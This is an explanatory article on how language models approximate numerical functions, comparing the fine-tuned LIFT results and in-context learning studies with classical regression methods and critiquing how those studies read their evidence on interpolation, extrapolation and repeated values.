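# How pretrained language models interpolate and extrapolate when used to approximate numerical functions

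## Using a language model to approximate a numerical function

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, a fragment of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, in a stage called pretraining. Because numbers can be written as text, the pretrained model can also perform regression, the statistical task of predicting one number from others. Given some pairs (x, y) and a new x, the model will generate a y.

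A language model used this way is a function approximator, an idea that Schlangen (2024) makes precise in *LLMs as Function Approximators*. If the instructions and examples are fixed and only the new x varies, the mapping from x to the model's response is a function, regardless of how the model computes it. This function may agree with the one that generated the examples when x is near them, but differ from it elsewhere.

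A simple example is a table of y = 0.9x for x from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.1, which contains 201 pairs with outputs from −9 to 9. The query is x = 15, where the function equals 13.5.

### From a table to text and back

The first step is to turn each row of data into text with a template. *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) labels the numbers "Feature 1" and "Output" and puts a blank line between examples. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) uses "X:" and "Y:". The query follows the same template but stops before the output, for example at "x = 15, y =", and the model supplies the rest. *From Words to Numbers* also rounds its inputs to two decimal places at this step, because long numbers cost money and use up the limited length of a prompt.

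Next comes the completion. Suppose the model handles numbers one digit at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one, say "1", adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The following rounds add "3", "." and "5", and then a line break or some other end marker. The probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(13.5) = p(1) × p(3 | 1) × p(. | 13) × p(5 | 13.) × p(end | 13.5)

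Every factor also depends on the prompt. The last factor, for the end marker, matters because it separates "12" from longer numbers that begin with the same digits. *LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024) points out that without an end marker, the probability of "12" would include those of 120 and 1,200. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) emphasises the difficulty that the size of the number stays open until late in the process. After "1" and "3", for example, the answer could still be 13.5, 135 or 1,350.

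Model families also split numbers into tokens differently. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. So 13.5 takes four tokens in the first group and three in the second, not counting the end marker.

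There are several ways to turn these probabilities into a single prediction. The simplest is to take the most probable token at every step (a "temperature" of 0), which Vacareanu and colleagues mostly did. Requeima and colleagues instead sampled 50 answers from the model and took the median. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, recall the standard statistical result that the mean minimizes expected squared error and the median minimizes expected absolute error.

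The choice between the mean and the median can change how a model is judged. If 49 of 50 answers are 13.5 and the other is 135 because the model dropped the decimal point, the median is still 13.5 but the mean is 15.93. The mean can also be a number that the model never wrote. If half the answers are 9 and half are 8.91, both of which are outputs in the table, the mean is 8.955, which is not. Someone who looked only at means would therefore miss that the model was repeating outputs from the table.

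The last step turns the string back into a number. In *LIFT*, a study of fine-tuned models, Dinh, Zeng and colleagues (2022) cut the text at the end marker and read the value from a string such as "y=10.35". If the value was not a number, they raised the temperature to 0.75 and tried up to five times. If those attempts failed, they used the mean of the training outputs. For the table above, that mean is 0, which would look like an ordinary prediction on a plot.

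All this describes a direct answer, a prediction made without written reasoning, tools or code. Vacareanu et al. and Akata et al. both told the model to output only the number. A model allowed to write and run a program can fit a straight line to the 201 pairs with a statistics package and report the package's prediction instead of its own.

### Two routes for the examples, and what "seen" means

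The model can be given the examples in two ways. One is fine-tuning, which is further training. Each row becomes a short training text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to make the correct answer's tokens more probable. Fine-tuning does not have to change every weight. In their fine-tuning experiments, Akata and colleagues froze the original weights and trained small extra matrices alongside them. After training, the prompt contains only the new x, and the examples affect the answer only through the trained weights.

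With in-context learning, the prompt contains the table of input-output pairs, followed by the query. The model uses these pairs to predict the output, but its weights don't change, so it doesn't retain the function once the pairs are removed from the prompt. Akata and colleagues supplied between 0 and 49 pairs in this way.

This gives the word "seen" several meanings. With in-context learning, the string "8.91" is in the model's input, so the model can copy it. A fine-tuned model doesn't have the string in its input, so if it answers 8.91, the value must come from its weights. A short decimal like 8.91 has almost certainly appeared somewhere in the pretraining text too, so saying that a single value was "seen in pretraining" tells us almost nothing. Familiar formulas and datasets are a bigger concern, and Vacareanu and colleagues made up new functions partly to reduce the chance that the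 functions had appeared in their models' training data.

A prediction can also draw on more than one source. Akata and colleagues fine-tuned models on many functions and then put examples of a new function in the prompt. When a model answers several queries in one response, its earlier answers are also in its context. *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) therefore distinguishes a "pointwise" protocol, with one query at a time, from a "joint" protocol, with several queries together. Under the joint protocol, a prediction might repeat an earlier prediction rather than any of the examples.

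### Inside and outside the examples

Interpolation means predicting the function's value at an input within the span of the example inputs, while extrapolation is prediction outside that span. For a function of one variable, the span is an interval, here from −10 to 10, so predicting at x = 3.14 is interpolation and predicting at x = 15 is extrapolation. Predicting at x = 3 is still interpolation if every example between −3 and 8 is removed, because examples remain on both sides. Interpolation therefore isn't necessarily easier, since a query in the middle of a wide gap can be much further from the nearest example than a query at x = 10.1, just outside the interval.

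Both terms are about inputs. Whether the correct output also lies beyond the example outputs depends on the function. Take a cosine sampled over several full periods: however far out the query is, the right answer stays between −1 and 1. (Machine-learning papers also speak of an "interpolation regime" when a model fits its training data with zero error. That is a separate idea.)

For a function with several inputs, the usual definition of interpolation and extrapolation uses the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the example inputs. In a plane, this is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as occurring when a new point is inside the hull or on its boundary, and extrapolation as occurring when it is outside. With one input, the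 hull is the interval from the smallest example to the largest, so the two definitions agree.

A query can fall within the range of each input and still lie outside the convex hull of the examples. If the examples are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), the query (8, 8) has both coordinates between 0 and 10 but lies well outside the triangle. With more inputs, it takes far more examples to make a query likely to fall inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, when d is large, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples. For d = 100, that is roughly 11 trillion. The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is therefore most useful for functions of one or two inputs.

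### Repeated values and in-range predictions

How a model gets x = 15 wrong matters. A repeated value is a prediction exactly equal to one of the example outputs, such as 9 or 8.91. An in-range prediction lies anywhere from the smallest to the largest example output, here −9 to 9. A prediction of 9.5 is neither, because it is higher than every example output, though still 4 too low.

Any value that repeats an example output is in range, but most in-range numbers are not example outputs. Of the 1,801 two-decimal numbers from −9.00 to 9.00, 201 are example outputs, so a random guess within the range would match one about 11% of the time.

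The claim that a model repeats example outputs is therefore stronger than the claim that its predictions stay within the range of those outputs, and it needs stronger evidence. A curve that flattens at the edge of a plot is enough to show that predictions stay in range. To show repetition, one has to compare the printed predictions with the example outputs, at the precision the model worked with, and find more matches than chance would produce. Such matches are evidence of retrieval or copying, while in-range predictions have many more possible causes, several of which are built into ordinary statistical methods.

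### What standard methods predict at x = 15

Least squares assumes a straight line and picks the slope and intercept that minimise the sum of squared errors. The 201 points lie exactly on a line, so this assumption lets the method recover the line and return 13.5.

A nearest-neighbour rule assumes only that close inputs have similar outputs. With one neighbour, it predicts the output at x = 15 by copying the output of the closest example, x = 10, which is 9. With five, it averages the outputs at x = 10, 9.9, 9.8, 9.7 and 9.6 and returns 8.82.

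A random forest averages the predictions of many regression trees. As *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains, each tree splits the inputs at thresholds midway between neighbouring examples and returns the average output in the region where the query lands. The last possible threshold in the table is 9.95, so x = 10, x = 15 and x = 1,000 all land in the same region. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019) explain in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* that a forest cannot predict outside the range of its training outputs, because its prediction is a weighted average of those outputs, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Their example is corn yields in Iowa, which have risen over the years with better seed and technology. Even when the upward trend is clear, a standard forest cannot predict a yield above the highest in its training data.

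For y = 0.9x, a forest whose trees split until each region holds a single example returns about 8.95. This is slightly below 9, the value at x = 10, because each tree trains on a random resample of the data, and more than a third of these resamples omit x = 10.

A Gaussian process takes a little more work. It weights the examples by their similarity to the query, and a function called the kernel defines similarity. The squared-exponential kernel, with unit variance and a length scale of 1, is

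k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2)

and, if the process has a mean of zero before it meets any data, the prediction at a new input x\* is

m(x\*) = k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

Here k\* lists the similarities between x\* and each example, K holds the similarities among the examples, I is the identity matrix, y lists the outputs, and σ is the assumed noise, set to 0.1. The nearest example to 15 is 5 units away, so the largest entry in k\* is exp(−12.5), about 0.000004. The inverse matrix can magnify such small numbers, but for this table the prediction stays within 0.04 of zero. It depends almost entirely on the initial assumption of a zero mean. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) describes this as mean reversion and recommends a non-zero mean or a less local kernel for extrapolation. A less local kernel works here. With k(x, x′) = xx′, which assumes a straight line through the origin, the same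 formula gives 13.5.

The table below adds a query in a gap: x = 3, after deleting the examples between −3 and 8.

| Predictor | x = 15 (true value 13.5) | x = 3 in the gap (true value 2.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| One nearest neighbour | 9 | 7.2 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 8.82 | 7.38 |
| Random forest, fully grown trees | about 8.95 | about 7.25 |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential kernel | about 0 | about 0 |
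| Gaussian process, linear kernel | 13.5 | 2.7 |

In the gap, every prediction is in range, and so is the correct value. For a steadily rising function like this, the in-range test therefore can't separate good predictions from bad ones there, and only the size of the error is informative. The five-neighbour rule predicts 8.82, which is exactly the example output at x = 9.8, even though the rule copied nothing. The two match because the mean of five evenly spaced numbers is always the middle one. Averaging four neighbours would give 8.865, which matches no example. A single match is therefore weak evidence of copying.

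In-range prediction at x = 15 is therefore normal for several respectable methods and does not by itself show that a predictor is broken. The 201 points fit a function that keeps climbing, one that levels off at 9 and one that falls back to 0, so choosing among them requires assumptions beyond the data. For the methods in the table, those assumptions are explicit in the choice of a line, a neighbourhood or a kernel, and the user can change them. A language model's assumptions are harder to identify. Lei and Cooper trace them to pretraining, the wording of the prompt and the way the user poses the queries, none of which specifies a class of functions. Researchers therefore have to infer the assumptions from the model's predictions in experiments.

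## Fine-tuned models: predictions in gaps and beyond the data

In 2022, Dinh and colleagues tested how language models fine-tuned on a function predict its values where they had no examples, both inside a gap in the data and beyond its edges. Their method, Language-Interfaced Fine-Tuning (LIFT), trains a language model on sentences made from rows of data, without changing the model's architecture or training objective. The two tests are in the paper's appendix, and most of the study measures accuracy on ordinary test data.

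### How the models learned a function

Each training text was a question, a separator and the answer. For the point (3.2, 2.88), the question would be "When we have x1=3.2, what should be y?" and the answer would be "y=2.88". At test time the model received only the question and answered it directly.

Dinh and colleagues fine-tuned two models, GPT-J and OpenAI's GPT-3. For GPT-J, an open model, they froze the 6 billion weights and trained low-rank adapters, which are small corrections, each the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter multiplies a 1,000-by-8 matrix by an 8-by-1,000 one, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. GPT-3's weights were not public, so they sent their training sentences to OpenAI's fine-tuning interface. By default they used Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model in the study.

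Both models were trained with the usual objective, which is to make the correct tokens more probable. The authors conjecture that this hurts regression, because the objective doesn't account for how far a wrong number is from the right one. They therefore chose the training settings that gave the lowest numerical error on a separate validation set.

For comparison, they fitted seven conventional methods to the same data: a cubic polynomial, a nearest-neighbour rule, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before), a small neural network, a Gaussian process and kernel ridge regression (which also weights examples by similarity).

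### The six functions

The test functions follow a suggestion from earlier work on how neural networks extrapolate. When there are several inputs, each function applies a one-variable formula to every input and averages the results. Dinh and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from −10 to 10 and rescaled the functions so that outputs fell between −9 and 9. This turns the linear function into y = 0.9x, the example used earlier. By default, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

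The table below lists the one-variable formulas, before rescaling and without noise, along with the training outputs and the correct outputs for the two tests, both calculated from the formulas. Rescaling changes the numbers but not whether a correct output lies inside the training range.

| Function | Formula | Training outputs, gap test | Correct outputs in the gap | Training outputs, extrapolation test | Correct output at x = 15 |
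|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | −10 to −3 and 3 to 10 | −3 to 3 | −10 to 10 | 15 |
| Quadratic | x² | 9 to 100 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 100 | 225 |
| Exponential | exp(0.2x) | 0.14 to 0.55 and 1.82 to 7.39 | 0.55 to 1.82 | 0.14 to 7.39 | 20.09 |
| Cosine | cos(0.5πx) | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| L1 norm | abs(x) | 3 to 10 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 | 15 |
| Piecewise linear | x − 1 below −3, 0 from −3 to 3, x + 1 above 3 | −11 to −4 and 4 to 11 | 0 | −11 to −4, 0, and 4 to 11 | 16, if the last piece continues |

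### Accuracy where the models had examples

Dinh and colleagues measured accuracy by relative absolute error (RAE). This divides the total error of the predictions by the total error of always guessing the mean output:

RAE = Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / Σ |ȳ − yᵢ|

Here ŷᵢ is a prediction, yᵢ the correct output and ȳ the mean output. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that always predicts the mean scores 1. The errors for functions of one variable were as follows.

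| Function | GPT-J | GPT-3 (Ada) | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Gaussian process | Cubic polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Quadratic | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Exponential | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Cosine | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.05 |
| L1 norm | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
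| Piecewise linear | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

An RAE of 0.06 on the linear function corresponds to an average error of about 0.27 on outputs that range from −9 to 9. Both language models had clearly learned the functions, but the simple nearest-neighbour rule was more accurate than either on all six.

A bigger model helped only a little. Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model at about 175 billion weights, had an error of 0.09 on the quadratic and 0.38 on the cosine, compared with 0.13 and 0.44 for Ada. On the linear function, both models had an error of 0.06.

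With two inputs instead of one, errors roughly doubled on most functions. With 50 inputs, GPT-3's RAE was between 0.99 and 1.35, so always predicting the mean would have done about as well or better. GPT-J needed too much memory to run with 50 inputs. In 50 dimensions, almost every test point lies outside the convex hull of any training set of this size, so by the strict definition these were extrapolation tests too. Most of the conventional methods also had an RAE close to 1 or higher, although the Gaussian process had an RAE of 0.13 on the linear function.

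GPT-3 did better on real data. It had the lowest error of any method on medical insurance costs (0.14, against 0.25 for the best conventional method) and on student grades (0.27 against 0.36). Both are public data sets older than GPT-3, so its pretraining text may have included them.

The models were also fairly good at reproducing noise. Dinh and colleagues generated 1,000 examples of each function, with noise whose standard deviation rose linearly from 0 at x = −10 to 2 at x = 10. They then drew 20 answers at each of 103 inputs, with the temperature set to 1 so that the answers varied. The standard deviation of the answers nearly matched that of the noise for both GPT-J and GPT-3, so the authors call the models calibrated.

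But all 103 inputs were between −10 and 10. Someone relying on the model at x = 15 would want its answers to spread out, as a warning that it had no data nearby. The calibration test doesn't cover this case, and the gap and extrapolation plots show only one prediction per input.

### Inside the gap

In the gap test, Dinh and colleagues trained the models on inputs from −10 to −3 and from 3 to 10, then queried them between −3 and 3. They plotted the predictions against the true curves but reported no error values. They concluded that LIFT interpolated well only on the linear function and did worse than the existing methods.

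They also write that all methods "fail to extrapolate and interpolate well for all functions". This probably means that no method did well on all six functions, not that every method failed on every function. Straight lines and parabolas are special cases of a cubic polynomial, so the cubic fit should fill the gap almost perfectly for both.

The six functions are not equally fair tests, and some of the failures tell us more than others.

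The piecewise function is the least informative test. Its examples stop at −4 on one side of the gap and start again at 4 on the other, and nothing in them indicates that the function is flat at 0 in between. A smooth curve across the gap would fit them equally well, so failing to predict the flat section shouldn't count against a language model.

Filling the gap in the cosine is difficult but possible. The gap spans one and a half periods, and the examples cover one and three quarters on each side. A method that identified the period could fill in the missing waves, which averaging nearby examples could not reproduce.

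For the quadratic and the L1 norm, the correct outputs in the gap are lower than every training output. A model that predicts only values within the range of the training outputs must therefore get them wrong, even though this is interpolation. At x = 0, its error is at least about 9% of the function's full span for the quadratic and 30% for the L1 norm. The nearest-neighbour rule and the random forest also cannot predict values outside the training range.

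The remaining function, the exponential, is the most informative case. It is nearly straight between −3 and 3. If rescaling stretches it over the full interval from −9 to 9, a straight line from one edge of the gap to the other would never be off by more than about half a unit. A model that could fill the gap in the linear function by drawing a line should therefore have come close here too, but the paper lists only the linear function as a success. This suggests that the models did not generally connect the two sides with a line, though we can't tell how large their errors were because the paper gives no error figures.

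### Beyond the edges

For the extrapolation test, Dinh and colleagues trained the models on 200 examples with inputs between −10 and 10, then plotted their predictions from −15 to 15. This is a small training set for LIFT. Elsewhere in the study, they found that 1,000 examples were enough for a small error on these functions, and that LIFT needed slightly more data than the best conventional methods to perform as well. Some of the poor predictions outside the training range might therefore occur because the models had not fully learned the function.

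The paper highlights its result for the quadratic. Outside the training interval, both language models' outputs stayed within the range of their outputs inside it. At x = 15, the correct output is 2.25 times the largest value in the interval, so the predictions there missed by more than the function's entire span over that interval. The paper reports similar behaviour on the other functions.

How much this matters again depends on the function:

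- On the linear function and the L1 norm, the correct value moves steadily away from the training range. At x = 15 on the rescaled linear function, an in-range prediction is at least 4.5 too low.
- The exponential has two different sides. To the right it climbs to 20.09, almost three times its value at x = 10. To the left it only sinks from 0.14 to 0.05, so a flat prediction would be nearly right.
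- On the cosine, an in-range prediction is no sign of failure, though a model could still be badly wrong about where the peaks are.
- The formula for the piecewise function stops at −10 and 10. It has a correct value at 15 only on the assumption that the outer pieces continue.

The conventional methods also had trouble extrapolating. Gradient-boosted trees predict a constant value past their last threshold, and the nearest-neighbour rule and the random forest level off in a similar way. Kernel ridge regression with a local kernel eventually returns to a default value, as the Gaussian process does, at a rate that depends on the length scale.

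The cubic polynomial continues the linear and quadratic functions correctly. Fitted to the exponential, it gives about 15.4 at x = 15, which is too low but far above anything in the training data. Fitted to the L1 norm, it gives about 23 instead of 15.

The small neural network uses ReLUs, units that each bend a line at one point, so its predictions follow a straight line beyond the last bend. This suits the L1 norm but underestimates the quadratic. Even with the correct slope at x = 10, the line would reach only 200 at x = 15, where the true value is 225.

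The language models therefore behaved like the nearest-neighbour and tree-based methods, whose predictions also stayed in range. The cubic and the neural network, fitted to the same 200 examples, predicted values outside the range and were roughly right.

### Did the models repeat values they had seen?

This study reports that LIFT "tends to output seen values (from training data) for extrapolation", which, read literally, means that it tends to repeat values from its training data.

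Dinh and colleagues give weaker support for this. They observe that, in the quadratic plot, the outputs beyond the edges of the data lie within the range of the outputs between those edges, which shows only that the predictions stay in that range.

A plot also could not establish that the models repeat training outputs, because nobody can tell 8.91 from 8.95 on a vertical axis marked at −10, 0 and 10. The authors do not report how many predictions exactly match one of the 200 training outputs. If the models wrote three decimals, only about one in-range prediction in a hundred would match by chance, so even a modest number of matches would be strong evidence of repetition.

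Replacing invalid answers with the mean of the training outputs could also have added some in-range points. The paper reports that invalid answers were very rare, so this can't explain the overall pattern.

If the LIFT models did repeat values, those values came from the fine-tuning data, through the trained weights. A prompted model can instead repeat a number from a few lines earlier in its prompt, so repetition in both would not imply the same cause.

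The evidence shows only that two models fine-tuned on 200 examples and answering directly did not continue a quadratic trend beyond the range of their data. Plots of several other functions looked similar. It is unclear whether the models repeated exact values. The models were also small and are now very old. The extrapolation plots cover GPT-J and GPT-3, by default in its smallest version, but none of the larger GPT-3 models in the accuracy tables.

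### Fine-tuned models since 2022

A brief search found no study that repeated the gap or extrapolation test on a fine-tuned language model from 2025 or 2026. Related work does not settle the question.

LIFT's basic method is still in use. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) describes a model that reads x as text and learns to write y as a string of tokens, with the same kind of objective. It draws several answers and combines them into one prediction, whereas LIFT normally took a single answer at temperature 0. If the combined prediction is a mean, it can hide repetition.

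Fine-tuning also makes newer models much more accurate. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), models learned to predict a material's bandgap, which is the energy an electron needs to start conducting, and its dielectric constant, which describes how the material responds to an electric field. Fine-tuning cut the typical bandgap error of Llama-3-70B by 72%, to 0.70 electronvolts, and that of GPT-4.1-mini by 47%, to 0.71. For the dielectric constant, the errors of the best models fell by about 90%. These overall scores don't show how well the models predict values beyond those in the training data.

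The same work casts some doubt on how far LIFT's calibration result carries over. The researchers ran each query ten times and measured how much the answers varied. After fine-tuning, errors generally went down, but the variation rose by 480% for Llama-3-70B on the dielectric constant and fell by 92% for Zephyr-7B on the bandgap. They conclude that for numerical tasks, this variation reflects how consistently a model formats its output and is a poor measure of its confidence. Dinh and colleagues had a cleaner test, because they knew the true noise at every input, but they tested two old models on synthetic functions, so their result may not hold for newer fine-tuned models.

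*TabularMath* (2026) is the closest thing to a modern extrapolation test. It turns 114 mathematical problems into programs that generate tables of inputs and exact answers, and nearly every test answer lies beyond the training range. With 128 rows of data, TabPFN v2.5, a transformer pretrained on tables, was the only tabular method whose median fit beat guessing the mean. But it got only 7.8% of the out-of-range answers exactly right, and increasing the data to 2,048 rows did not close the gap.

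GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, got 39.2% right without fine-tuning. It saw the rows in its prompt, and it can reason in writing before it answers. Its score shows that many of the rules were recoverable from the rows, but not how the same model would do if it had been fine-tuned on them and had to answer directly.

Some evidence suggests that newer models might do better than GPT-J. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on inputs and outputs of simple functions such as x + 5 and 3x. According to its title, language models can "infer and verbalize" structure scattered across their training data. A model that has inferred "multiply by 3" has the rule it needs for an input of any size, but inferring or stating a rule is a different skill from predicting y at a distant x. In one of the tasks, each training prompt also contained three examples of the function,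 so the model could draw on its prompt as well as its weights.

Fine-tuning can also change the kinds of functions a model tends to predict in general, as Akata and colleagues found when they trained models on many smooth random curves. It can also do harm that doesn't show up in ordinary test scores. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes models that keep their test accuracy on reasoning tasks while getting worse on data unlike their training set.

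Repeating the LIFT tests on a current model would require only the six functions, a few hundred examples of each, and a count of the predictions outside the interval that exactly match a training output.

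## Prompted models: predictions between the examples

Unlike a fine-tuned model, a prompted model can compare the query directly with each example. Within the range of those examples, prompted models often predict well and behave much like a method that averages nearby examples. But the best models are more accurate than such an average on linear functions, and much less accurate on tables with many columns.

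### Early results on made-up functions

Vacareanu and colleagues tested 12 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. They gave each model 50 noise-free examples of a function and had it directly predict the output for a 51st input. Some functions were linear. Others were the three Friedman functions, which are standard nonlinear test problems with four or five relevant inputs. The rest were new formulas, such as a rising line with two waves added, for x from 0 to 100.

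In one linear task, the output depended on only one of three inputs. Over 100 runs, Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14, close to the 0.12 of linear regression. GPT-4 had an error of 2.26, gradient boosting 2.58 and a random forest 5.32. On the line with waves, eight of the ten best methods were language models. The language models struggled with functions computed by randomly initialised neural networks. The conventional methods ran on default settings, and a random forest, which predicts in steps, is a weak baseline for a straight line with only 50 points.

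A more informative comparison is with 70 nearest-neighbour rules, which used 1 to 11 neighbours with various weightings and distance measures. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet beat all 70 on every dataset, and the nine best methods were all language models on every dataset except one of the Friedman functions. So at least the stronger models were doing something better than copying or averaging nearby examples.

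The query, the 51st input, came from the same distribution as the 50 examples. For functions of one variable, the query has a 2/51 chance (about 4%) of falling outside the range of the examples, so these tasks almost always tested interpolation. With four or five variables, many queries lie outside the convex hull of the examples, but few lie far from it.

### Functions drawn from a known Gaussian process

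When a test function comes from a hand-written formula, nobody knows how well an ideal learner could predict it after, say, ten examples. Akata and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing their test functions from Gaussian processes. A kernel defines a distribution of functions, and Gaussian process regression with that kernel makes the best possible predictions for functions drawn from it.

They used two kernels, each with length scales of 1 and 8. The squared-exponential kernel produces very smooth curves, while the Matérn ½ kernel produces jagged ones with no defined slope at any point. For each of the four combinations, and for one to four inputs, they drew 200 functions. Inputs were uniformly distributed between 0 and 29. The functions and the noise each had a variance of 0.001. In the main tests, they gave three Qwen-3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, between 0 and 49 examples,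 and the models answered directly.

The study has two reference curves. The lower one is the error of Gaussian process regression on the same data. The upper one is the expected error of a rule that copies the output of the nearest example. If that example is at distance d, the copied output and the correct one differ by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and variance

V(d) = 2σ_f² + 2σ_ε² − 2k(d)

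where σ_f² is the variance of the function, σ_ε² that of the noise, and k(d) the kernel. The noise counts twice because both outputs contain it. The mean absolute value of such a difference is √(2/π) × √V(d). Averaging over the likely distances to the nearest of n − 1 other points on an interval of length L gives

E|error| = √(2/π) ∫ √V(d) × (2(n − 1)/L) × (1 − 2d/L)ⁿ⁻² dd

with d running from 0 to L/2. (The published integral leaves out the square root, although the derivation includes it. With the stated variances, that version would give a reference of about 0.003 at most, far below the error that noise alone causes, so this is probably a typo.)

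The Qwen models' errors were well below the nearest-neighbour curve and generally approached the Gaussian process curve as the number of examples grew. The 14B and 32B models were clearly better than the 8B model but not significantly different from each other. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models do not simply recall outputs from earlier in the prompt.

But beating the nearest-neighbour curve is easy here. The stated variances imply these expected errors:

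| Predictor | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|
| The true function, known exactly | 0.025 |
| Mean of five examples, all very close to the query | 0.028 |
| Always answering 0 | 0.036 |
| Copying one example very close to the query | 0.036 |
| Copying one example far from the query | 0.050 |

Copying one neighbour copies its noise, which is as large as the signal, so even at its best this rule does no better than always answering 0. A low error therefore rules out copying a single neighbour, but not averaging a few. The models also came close to the Gaussian process on smooth functions of one input, where the process can average many nearby examples and bring its error close to 0.025. This is better evidence of learning.

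On functions with the short length scale, the models' error was sometimes lower than the Gaussian process's. On average, no predictor can beat a Gaussian process with the right kernel and noise, so the models must have done better by chance or because the reference Gaussian process had imperfect settings.

The result for several inputs is weaker than it looks. Akata and colleagues found no noticeable difference in error between functions of one input and functions of up to four, and they call this particularly impressive. However, 49 points are very sparse in a four-dimensional cube with sides of 29. The nearest example is typically about 7 units away, and at that distance the smoothest kernel in the study, as printed, gives a correlation of only about 0.05. The examples then contain almost no information about the query, and an answer near 0 is close to the best possible. (The more common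 form of this kernel squares the length scale. If the experiments used that form, the correlation would be about 0.7, and there would be more to learn.)

Other model families did worse. Among the Llama models, only the 70B version beat the nearest-neighbour curve, and only occasionally. Gemma models did better. Mistral models did very badly, and the 24B version was apparently worse than the 7B one. Answering 0 every time would have given a smaller error than any model above the nearest-neighbour curve.

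*Large Language Models Are Good In-Context Function Learners* (Voudouris, Akata and Schulz, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights received up to 199 examples. Errors were significantly lower on smoother functions, but the amount of noise made no significant difference.

### Which kernel the predictions resemble

Errors measure how accurate the predictions are, but not what the language model assumes about the function. To infer these assumptions, Akata and colleagues fitted Gaussian processes with different kernels to the examples in each prompt, then calculated how probable the language model's answer was under each process. The kernel that makes the answers most probable should approximate the language model's assumptions.

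For functions of one input, the models' answers were most probable under the Matérn ½ kernel, which generates jagged functions, and least probable under the squared-exponential kernel, which generates smooth ones. This held even when the functions being approximated were smooth, and the abstract presents it as a finding about the models' bias.

A jagged kernel can score a higher likelihood without predicting the answers more closely, because it spreads its probability more widely between examples and so penalises a poor answer less. Suppose two processes make the same prediction and an answer is 0.3 away from it. The answer's log-likelihood is about −3.1 under a process with a standard deviation of 0.1, and about −0.2 under one with a standard deviation of 0.3.

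Akata and colleagues checked for this by replacing the language model with an actual Gaussian process that had a smooth kernel. Its predictions were also more probable under the jagged kernel, so the uncorrected method can't identify even a known kernel. To correct for this, they added the same extra variance, estimated from the data, to every process. The preference then moved towards smoother kernels, by an amount that depended on the functions. Within the squared-exponential family, the language models' answers still fitted short length scales better than long ones, as in the original finding. This suggests that the models give distant examples less influence than they should on slowly varying functions.

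The study also reports that the preferred kernel gets smoother as the number of inputs rises, but this may be another artefact. With four inputs, the 8B model's 19,200 predictions had a total log-likelihood of −16,900 under the jagged kernel, an average of −0.88 each. The processes used for scoring had a function variance of 1, a thousand times the stated value. With that variance and no useful examples, a process would give an answer of 0 a log-likelihood of −0.92. The scores are therefore about what one would expect if the models answered close to 0 and the examples hardly mattered. Smooth kernels would then score higher only because their predictive distributions are slightly narrower.

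### Training models towards smooth functions

Akata and colleagues then tried to change these assumptions by training small adapters on prompts that contained examples of smooth functions, drawn from the squared-exponential kernel with length scale 8. Unlike in LIFT, the prompts at test time still contained examples, taken from a new function.

They compared supervised fine-tuning, which LIFT also used, with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers, and the algorithm gives higher rewards to those with smaller numerical errors, making them more probable.

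Both methods brought errors on new functions closer to the Gaussian process curve, but they differed on jagged functions, which were not in the training data. The table gives the 8B model's log-likelihood under the smooth kernel before and after 2,000 training steps. The kernel is the same throughout, so the problem with wide distributions does not affect the comparison between columns.

| Test functions | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
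|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| Jagged | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |

Supervised fine-tuning made predictions on jagged functions fit the smooth kernel less well, while reinforcement learning improved the fit on both jagged and smooth functions. The researchers take this to suggest that models learn something more general from reinforcement learning and partly memorise during supervised fine-tuning. The evidence is mixed. Even on smooth functions, supervised fine-tuning slightly lowered the 14B model's score, from −3,500 to −3,690, and reinforcement learning raised it only to −3,320.

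### Labelling points in a plane

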